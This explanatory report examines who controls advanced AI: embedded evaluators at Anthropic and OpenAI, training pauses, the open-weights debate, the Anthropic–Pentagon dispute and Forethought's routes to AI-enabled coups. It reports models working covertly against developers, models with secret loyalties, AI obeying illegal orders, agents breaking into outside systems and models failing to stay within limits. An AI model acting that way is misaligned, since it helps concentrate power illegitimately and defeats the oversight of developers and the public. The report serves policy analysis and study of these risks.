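Embedded evaluators are supposed to make that kind of checking possible. They are outsiders who work inside a company, as bank supervisors sometimes do, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started work. METR's six staff have office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

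Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute these without revealing the redacted material. Outsiders had reason to expect worse terms, because Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) collects most of their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce gives its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

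| Evaluator | Company | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Publishes without approval, subject to redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Part of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Anthropic pays; early stage |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
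| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have evaluators, but only METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes close to what Amodei and Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of OpenAI's assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approach Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers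 worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as essential to the agreement. Readers who know what an evaluator could not check are less likely to take its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

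Employees also have to be willing to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes his account, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report. Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, employees who believe Balesni will tell evaluators less.

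Financial ties may also compromise evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Several evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

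The companies choose their evaluators, set the terms, and can end the arrangements or let them lapse. If METR stopped working with Anthropic, the public would soon find out, and the company would have to answer awkward questions. While the arrangements last, evaluators can make a company explain itself, but they cannot punish it, stop a training run or dismiss anyone.

### Rules for the models

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish documents that describe how their models should behave, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls the Model Spec. Both tell the models not to help anyone seize power illegitimately. If training makes the models follow this rule, an official or executive who wanted to use AI in a coup would have to get around the AI's refusal, much as earlier plotters had to deal with officers who would not obey.

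The weakness is that the company writes the rule and trains the model. A leader who wanted a model without the rule could order a separate version for internal use and leave the published document unchanged. The leader would need engineers to carry out the order, and one of them might object or talk to the press. That protection weakens as AI takes over more of the engineering.

Evaluators might also miss a secret loyalty that a company's own leaders had built into a model. Apollo is looking for models that work against their developers' intentions, and this loyalty would be intended. To find it, someone would have to look for it specifically, in the models the company uses internally as well as those it sells.

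In a podcast interview in February, Amodei suggested that "systems of representative government" could have some input into Claude's constitution, but said he wouldn't do it today because legislation is so slow. Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, once asked about 1,000 Americans what the constitution should say. Obsolete dismisses such exercises as "dressed up 'market research'", because the company decides whether to use the answers and never asks whether it should build the AI at all.

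### Delays and pauses

The most tangible evidence of restraint is that both companies have held back work in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It paused training again in September after its agents had reached outside systems. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its set limits (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited at most seven weeks longer than planned for a new flagship model.

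Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It says it will wait longer if its safety and security work is not good enough by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, while smaller-scale research continues.

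Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and wants a regulator to be able to extend it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if AI escaped human control after six more generations of Claude, six 14-day waits would delay the disaster by 84 days. He thinks anyone who may be about to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

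Häggström's calculation assumes that people learn nothing useful in the extra time. Amodei wants the wait so that researchers can study a new model before it helps build the next one, and they might find a serious fault in 14 days. But METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so researchers may have less time with each generation and more to check.

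Some of these measures do little about concentration of power. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, and Musk has suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public even though research was unlikely to slow. A company that stops releasing models while its research continues will have better AI than anyone else can use. The delay in training is better in this respect because it also holds back Anthropic's own systems.

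The companies can end any of these pauses whenever they choose. The public learned of Anthropic's November delay only on the last day of that month. METR's staff could presumably tell if the training started early, but without them, outsiders would have to rely on the company or on leaks.

### Who gains from a slower pace

Sceptics think a slowdown would suit the companies calling for it. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but doesn't want him to set the pace. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes readings of Amodei's proposal that range from a "marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" to a plan that falls far short of what is needed. Quartz had already read Amodei's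 January warning about the dangers of AI as partly "a positioning statement" for his company.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that rules for frontier companies would let the few that can afford large legal teams write the regulations and shut out newcomers. He also says that Amodei does not consider how to control the officials who would hold the off switch. Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025.

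Some of Amodei's proposals don't fit this theory well. He wants American states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than Congress, and he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules. A company trying to protect itself through regulation would normally want one lenient national law and immunity for obeying it. His proposals would also apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt most start-ups but not one that was about to catch up.

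Defenders also reply that the pauses were a significant sacrifice. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is half of it. Google, meanwhile, has released four frontier models since mid-October.

Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, after falling below their offer price the week before. Investors were apparently not alarmed, but the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Amodei had also said that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helped to write, and shares in several software companies fell.

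Giving up six weeks does make it less likely that the slowdown is only for show. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would hold back when it mattered most, since six weeks is a small sacrifice compared with giving up the lead altogether. A sincere leader can also benefit from a slowdown, because it would stay ahead if every company slowed by the same amount.

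## The views that states, or ordinary corporate power, are the greater danger

People who distrust Altman and Amodei might want governments to take control of advanced AI from them, but some sceptics think that would be worse, because governments have a longer record of abusing power and AI would make such abuse easier. Others doubt that superintelligence deserves so much attention. They see the AI companies as big firms with too much market power and too many political friends, a problem societies have faced before.

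### Governments as the likelier tyrants

Governments have armies, police and prisons. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated in *Death by Government* (1994) that governments murdered nearly 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. Historians dispute the total, but no company killed on a similar scale in that period.

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict control of AI would itself concentrate power. To stop people from building a dangerous model, a government has to find out who owns enough computers to build one, decide who may use them and punish anyone who disobeys. The government and a few licensed companies would then have the strongest models, and everybody else would depend on them.

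This argument gets stronger as AI becomes more powerful, so people who expect superintelligence cannot easily dismiss it. But an agency that could only stop a training run would have no model of its own to misuse. The danger is greater when the officials who decide what others may build also use the resulting models, as a defence ministry would.

### The letter on open weights

Many of these sceptics favour open weights and a large number of competitors. Their best-known statement is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter signed on 24 July by 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. Microsoft (2026), which hosts a copy, counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's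 lonely island* (2026).

The signatories argue that competition keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". A customer who has downloaded a model can alter it, and no supplier can take it away. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, which can break in ways that outsiders cannot detect. A government that wanted to change what AI tells people could pressure five companies, but it would struggle to reach everyone with a copy of an open model.

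The letter appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, many of which have open weights. None of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, and Nvidia sells chips to people who run models of either kind. OpenAI and Google, which signed later, sell closed models, but signing required little of them, because the letter is a request for restraint from policymakers and does not oblige anyone to release anything.

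Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement that Anthropic published. He said Anthropic had never advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He too fears states. According to the longer text in IT-Online's *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights* (2026), his main fear is that an authoritarian government will train a superior model and use it for conquest or repression. Such a government could keep the model secret, so rules about open weights would make no difference. He would rather deny such governments advanced chips. He also wants safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

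Critics of such tests include David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, who warns of regulatory capture, in which rules end up protecting the companies they were meant to restrain (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). Anthropic has also faced government restrictions. Constantin points out that the company made much the same case as the letter in June, when the US government pulled its Fable 5 model (*Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, 2026).

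### Attackers, and the cost of running a model

Open weights also help attackers. The signatories admit that developers lose control of a model once they release it, but say defenders need models as good as the attackers'. The July attack on Hugging Face, by agents running on OpenAI's closed models, is a good example of this need. Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with a commercial model, but its safety guardrails blocked the work. The company then switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open model, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*.

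Amodei thinks biology is different because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with materials that are easy to buy, while defending against it would take years at best. This is a strong reply because engineers can often repair software within days, but nobody can vaccinate a population that fast. The case for open weights is therefore much stronger for models that are good at hacking than for those good at virology. Since nobody can recall published weights, any test for dangerous biological skills has to come before release.

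Open weights reduce the concentration of power less than the letter implies, because people still need computers to run them. Amodei made this point in August, according to Fortune (2026), but critics of big business had made it earlier. Widder, Whittaker and West argued in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that a few large companies still control the computing power, data and software tools that open models need.

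News Anyway reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes one byte, the weights fill 2.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so just loading the model takes 20 chips, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A university or a medium-sized company could afford that, but most people would have to rent computers from a cloud provider. Training a successor costs far more, and a developer that has published one model can keep the next one closed.

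### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the clearest case so far of a government punishing an AI company for refusing a request. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) contains documents from both sides.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei wrote to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He repeatedly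 offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them, and gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

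Amodei replied publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

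Hegseth's best argument was about accountability. He wrote that the president and the American people should decide the fate of their armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". A defence secretary answers to the president and Congress, and through them to voters, while Amodei does not. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

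But Anthropic had much less than a veto. It could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, alter a deployed model, or switch it off. Its restrictions were contract terms, and a buyer who disliked them could go elsewhere, but Hegseth went well beyond refusing to buy.

Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The law Hegseth relied on concerns sabotage by an adversary, and the judge found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary. She also noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

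On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, which covers risks from "any person" and not just an adversary. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the court found Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the order. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The California judge had found little significance in either episode. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

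The California injunction still blocks the wider ban, but the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own supply chain. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that "falls out of favor", as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant one.

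The dispute supports the view that governments are a greater danger than companies, since a president and a defence secretary tried to cut a large company off from much of its market within hours of a deadline. It gives less support to the idea that competition is a safeguard, because OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A government that wants AI for surveillance needs only one willing supplier, so a company's refusal is easier to ignore when it has many competitors.

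### One national project or several private ones

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build AI at or beyond human level. A single project could end the race between American companies and would have only one set of models to protect from theft. Congress could also supervise one project more directly than it supervises five companies.

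In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson leaned against a single project. They found its effects on racing and security hard to predict. A government project might slow down because it had no domestic rivals, or speed up because it had public money and was competing with China. They thought the added concentration of power was a clearer drawback.

Having more projects also means having more leaders who might abuse their position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leaders of any one project have a 5 per cent chance of trying to seize power. If there is only one project, and half of such attempts would succeed, the risk is 2.5 per cent. Five projects make an attempt about five times as likely, so they are safer only if rivals cut the chance of success to below about 10 per cent:

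5 × 5% × 10% = 2.5%

Rivals with nearly equal systems might well be able to stop a company from seizing power, because they could detect an attempt and help a government resist it. If one company were far ahead, its rivals probably couldn't stop it, and five projects would then be more dangerous than one.

In a national project, individual employees would have to make the refusal that Anthropic made as a company, and the government could dismiss them or prosecute them for leaking secrets. Several private projects therefore look better to someone who mainly fears a power grab, at least while none gets far ahead of the others. There is more reason to want a single national project if the main fear is that competition will lead to an uncontrollable AI.

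### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that superintelligence is about to change everything. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They argue that adopting AI products takes longer than inventing the methods or building the products. Factories took about forty years to get much benefit from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and banks to take at least as long to benefit from AI.

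They also distinguish an AI system's capabilities from the power people give it. They think a highly capable system can do little harm without access to bank accounts or weapons, and they expect much human work to become supervising AI. They would rather make society resilient to misuse than restrict AI to a few trusted companies, because they think that restriction would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They agree with the open-weights letter on this.

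In September 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explained that calling AI a "normal" technology did not mean it was trivial or predictable. Two months later they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with people who expect much faster change. Both sides agreed that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that governments should watch for a secret burst of recursive self-improvement.

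If AI is a normal technology, companies' power comes mainly from things they can own. Nvidia designs most of the chips for advanced AI, and Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run most of the world's cloud computing. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, reported that the cloud companies had gained rights over OpenAI and Anthropic by investing in them, and that the deals required the two developers to spend much of the money on the investors' cloud services. Google can also put its AI in front of everyone who uses its search engine or an Android phone, which a start-up with a better model cannot do.

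These critics think talk of superintelligence flatters the companies. An opinion piece in ITWeb, a South African technology site, argues that companies promising extraordinary capabilities can present themselves as indispensable advisers on their own regulation. The piece also objects to saying that an AI system has "gone rogue", because people gave the system its permissions and failed to supervise it. That is a fair description of this summer's break-ins, which began with tests the companies had designed. But what the companies say about superintelligence could still be true, even if it flatters them. Marketing also does not explain Coxon's warning, because he gave up money to make it.

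### The East India Company

Gautam Mukunda argues in a 2026 Bloomberg column that the AI companies are competing for power as well as profit. He notes that executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind sat with heads of government at that year's G7 summit in France as if they were equals, and he compares their companies to the British East India Company.

English merchants founded the East India Company in 1600, and it came to rule much of India. It minted coins, ran courts and commanded about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army. In 1765 it won the right to tax Bengal, and raised those taxes during a famine that killed at least a million people. In the 1770s nearly a quarter of the House of Commons owned its shares or took its money. Britain took over its territory and army only after the Indian uprising of 1857.

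The comparison shows that a company can govern terribly without any new technology, and how it can weaken the legislature that ought to control it. Mukunda sees a modern parallel in a Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress, on which AI billionaires spent more than $29 million. The winner had co-sponsored an AI safety bill that the industry opposed, but Mukunda thinks every American politician now knows the risk of defying the industry.

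The comparison with the East India Company fails on relations with the state. The East India Company had a royal charter and a legal monopoly, and it ruled people who had no vote in Britain and lived months away by sea. Anthropic has no army, and its main offices are in the United States, whose government tried to blacklist it. But the East India Company depended on Indian soldiers, and the uprising of 1857 began when some of them mutinied. A company that ruled through obedient machines would not face a mutiny, so on this point the comparison may understate the danger.

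### Antitrust and public computing power

Critics of corporate power mostly want governments to use antitrust law, which limits monopolies, and to provide computing power as a public service. Breaking up a company or forcing it to share what it controls would reduce its leaders' power, whatever their motives.

American antitrust cases against Google and Meta, which both own frontier AI developers, have moved slowly. Both cases began in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. A year later he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because chatbots such as ChatGPT had begun to compete with Google. But he ordered the company to share some search data with rivals and banned exclusive distribution deals, including deals for its Gemini chatbot. Google appealed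 in January 2026, and the government appealed in February. The FTC, which sued Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, lost in November 2025 and appealed two months later.

Public computing power is at an early stage. The US National Science Foundation has run a pilot programme for researchers since 2024. California passed a law in 2025 to plan a public cluster called CalCompute, with a report due by January 2027. The European Union plans up to five much larger centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Smaller clusters would let academics test models without asking a company's permission, but they would not produce a rival to GPT-6.2 Astra. Clusters large enough to produce one would put frontier AI in the hands of governments, which is what sceptics of the state want to avoid.

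Antitrust also doesn't address the risk of losing control of AI, and might increase it, because splitting one developer into two would add a competitor to the race. Amodei wants companies to agree on a slower pace, which antitrust law may forbid.

### Whether recent progress refutes the sceptics

AI has improved faster than many sceptics expected. The best public models gained about 20 points on Epoch's index in a year. People who said in early 2025 that language models were close to their limits were wrong.

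Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that their argument was about adoption. A model can score higher on a test without changing how any hospital or bank works. Hong's six models fell short as employees, and Anthropic's revenue is still tiny compared with world output. But that revenue is growing too fast to fit easily with decades of slow adoption, unless growth soon slows sharply.

A more serious difficulty is that AI companies can use their own AI in research without waiting for regulators, retraining a profession or persuading a cautious buyer. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. Adoption could therefore be slow almost everywhere else and still be fast in AI development, the industry where it matters most for recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would then hold only if the need for experiments, computing power or human judgement slowed that research, and it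 is not yet clear that it will.

### What would change their minds

Supporters of open weights ask for protections against "real and demonstrated harms". By that standard, a deadly attack with an open model would count against their position if a closed developer could have prevented it. Waiting for such evidence is risky because the first demonstration might be a pandemic. People who fear governments more than companies should also reconsider if a developer successfully defied an elected government, for example by switching off a system that the government's army depended on, which Anthropic had no means of doing.

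The early deployment of AI that can do everything people can do would be the main evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, as they have said themselves. An earlier sign would be a developer whose lead kept growing because its models did most of its research, even though its rivals had as many chips and customers. METR's finding that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress points in that direction, but OpenAI has so far kept up with Anthropic.

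## Whether control of advanced AI could become control of a country

Critics of the AI companies have to explain how someone who controlled an AI system could end up controlling a government. The most detailed explanation is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of very advanced AI. They assume systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. No system does all of that yet, but many researchers and company leaders think one plausibly could within five or ten years. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about coups by heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officials, in democracies as well as dictatorships.

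### Why rulers have needed other people

A general who wants to arrest a legislature needs drivers, radio operators and riflemen, and a president who wants to ruin an opponent needs tax inspectors and prosecutors. Any of these people can refuse, stall or warn somebody. Even dictators need the support of enough soldiers, officials and workers. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

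Officials cannot always stop an order by refusing it. In October 1973 Richard Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order. But the public could see that something was wrong, and Nixon left office within ten months. If an AI system trained to obey the president had been doing the department's work, he could have dismissed the prosecutor without anyone resigning.

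Forethought estimates that if AI became as efficient as the human brain, a leading company could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030, all working day and night. That assumption is very uncertain, but a ruler would not need billions of copies to staff a government, since the US federal government has fewer than three million civilian employees.

People who seize power ordinarily have to reward the officers who helped them, and then worry about which of those officers will plot against them next. If AI systems under the new ruler's control could do the officers' work, he could replace even his closest allies.

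### AI that obeys one leader

Forethought names three developments that would make a coup much easier: an AI workforce loyal to one leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

A leader could get a loyal AI workforce openly. Presidents and chief executives have legitimate authority, so their requests for obedient AI can sound reasonable. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a rival power buys robots to replace its soldiers, and the head of state argues that as commander-in-chief he should be able to command them. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody settles what the robots should do when the two conflict, so in some situations they obey an illegal order.

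Whether an order is lawful would be hard to settle even with plenty of time. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a supreme court can disagree about which orders are lawful, and a robot that had to choose between them would help decide who governs. Human operators make such judgements for today's military AI. Forethought wants autonomous weapons to refuse some orders even when a commander insists the orders are legal, though few commanders would welcome this.

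The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its restrictions on Claude is an example of the pressure developers can face to remove such limits. Nothing suggests that Hegseth was planning a coup, but once an army is used to buying AI without these limits, a later leader with worse intentions has one less obstacle.

Obedient AI could also help a leader who never used force. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could have every donor to the opposition audited and leave his own donors alone. He could also use AI to replace employees who might otherwise leak the plan, including those at an electoral commission. Elections would continue, but he would find them easier to win.

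### AI with a secret loyalty

A secret loyalty would be most dangerous in AI that an army or a government relied on. Forethought thinks the leaders of an AI company are the people most likely to be behind one, because they decide how the company develops its models and might by then have replaced the engineers who would otherwise notice. Models that help to build their successors could pass the loyalty on, so an army that inspected only the finished product might be checking too late.

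There is little evidence so far that anyone could do this. Researchers have trained experimental models to conceal their aims, but Forethought calls the deception basic and easy to discover. It also thinks it would be hard today to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without colleagues noticing. Detection may improve as fast as concealment. The danger is greatest if one company's AI is much better than anyone else's, because outside auditors would then be using weaker systems to examine stronger ones.

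### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

A small group with much better AI than everyone else might be able to take control of a country even if the army had not adopted AI. It could use its systems to plan a political campaign, find gaps in a constitution or break into government networks.

Forethought expects access to advanced AI to narrow in two ways. Fewer companies may be able to compete, since the largest training run was expected to cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and a government might merge the remaining companies into one project. Access may also narrow inside each company. Many employees can now use models with few safety restrictions, and the public gets a more restricted version some months later. As models become more dangerous, companies will have good reasons to let fewer people use them. A chief executive could exempt himself from the restrictions,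 and a head of state could demand access, citing national security.

Precautions against misuse can make a coup easier. If a company withholds a model that is very good at hacking, it keeps the model from criminals but also from people who might need it to defend a legislature's computers. Forethought proposes sharing such systems first with those who protect critical networks, under supervision, and sharing AI for strategy much more widely.

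The three developments could combine in several ways. The table sets out the main routes to power that Forethought describes.

| Route | Likeliest plotter | What has to exist first | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI obeys one person | Head of state or senior officer | Autonomous weapons in wide use | Several officials must approve major orders |
| Military AI has a secret loyalty | Head of an AI company | Autonomous weapons in wide use | Armies buy from several independent developers |
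| Plotters hack military AI | Anyone with far better hacking systems | Autonomous weapons in wide use, with shared weaknesses | Defenders get the best hacking systems first |
| Plotters build weapons in secret | Head of a dominant company, or a head of state | Automated weapons research and factories | Governments supervise weapons research |
| A conventional coup, or a gradual takeover by an elected leader | Head of state or military officials | AI that is very good at strategy or persuasion | Many people get access to the same AI |

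Three of the five routes require autonomous weapons in wide use, and no army has yet replaced its soldiers with them. The secret build-up requires even more new technology. A gradual takeover by an elected leader requires the least, and it is open mainly to people who already hold office. Rules against models helping anyone seize power could obstruct all five routes, provided the plotters had no version of the model without those rules.

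### Wealth and what people believe

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that if AI replaces much human labour, most income will go to the owners of capital and land. Workers would then have much less chance of gaining influence through hard work. A leading company or country might also use a temporary advantage to buy up scarce minerals and sites for power stations, file huge numbers of patents, or shape regulations in its favour.

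Governments might be less responsive to citizens who pay little tax. Countries that live on oil revenue often have unaccountable rulers, and Forethought suggests that revenue from AI could have the same effect. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with a story in which an invented company, Apex AI, gains influence over the American government without anyone dissolving the legislature or cancelling an election. In the story, AI companies provide most of the government's tax revenue by 2032. When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a competitor, economic models built on Apex's own AI predict disaster, and the proposal is quietly dropped.

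The comparison with oil also gives a reason for doubt, because many oil states took over the companies that pumped their oil. A government that depended on Apex for most of its revenue would have equally strong motives to please the company and to seize it. If it seized the company, power might end up with the politicians.

An AI company would first have to become vastly larger. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow about 160-fold from its rate in the third quarter of 2026 to equal a tenth of present world output. That would take more than seven years if revenue doubled every year, or about two years if it grew thirteenfold every year, as it roughly did over the past year. Very few companies have ever sustained growth close to the faster rate. 80,000 Hours considers an extreme case in which one company or country ends up with over 99 per cent of the world's resources, but calls it speculative.

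Control over information could weaken resistance to all of this. A company might use AI to lobby each member of Congress with tailored arguments and offers of help with re-election. It could also keep its best systems secret so that opponents would not know what they were facing. 80,000 Hours doubts that such interference would produce extreme concentration of power without the other routes. Even an AI system more persuasive than any human lobbyist would have to compete with other companies' systems, unless one company controlled most of what people heard.

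People might also run out of time. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would then have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. A legislature that needs months to hold hearings would do badly at that speed, even if nobody was trying to deceive it.

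### Whether one company can pull far ahead

The danger from companies, as opposed to governments, depends largely on one company getting far ahead of the others. That has not happened yet. Google led Epoch's capability index in November 2025, but a year later Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first. At the index's recent pace of about 20 points a year, a tie means the two are at most a few weeks apart. On the Artificial Analysis index, Gemini 4 Carbon lost first place within three weeks of its release.

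However, only a few companies take turns in the lead. According to Forethought, by April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge.

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, and developers often use a model internally for months before releasing it. One company could therefore have a larger lead than the public scores show. Competition for customers limits how long a company can delay a release, but a company that could earn more by keeping a model for its own research might not release it at all.

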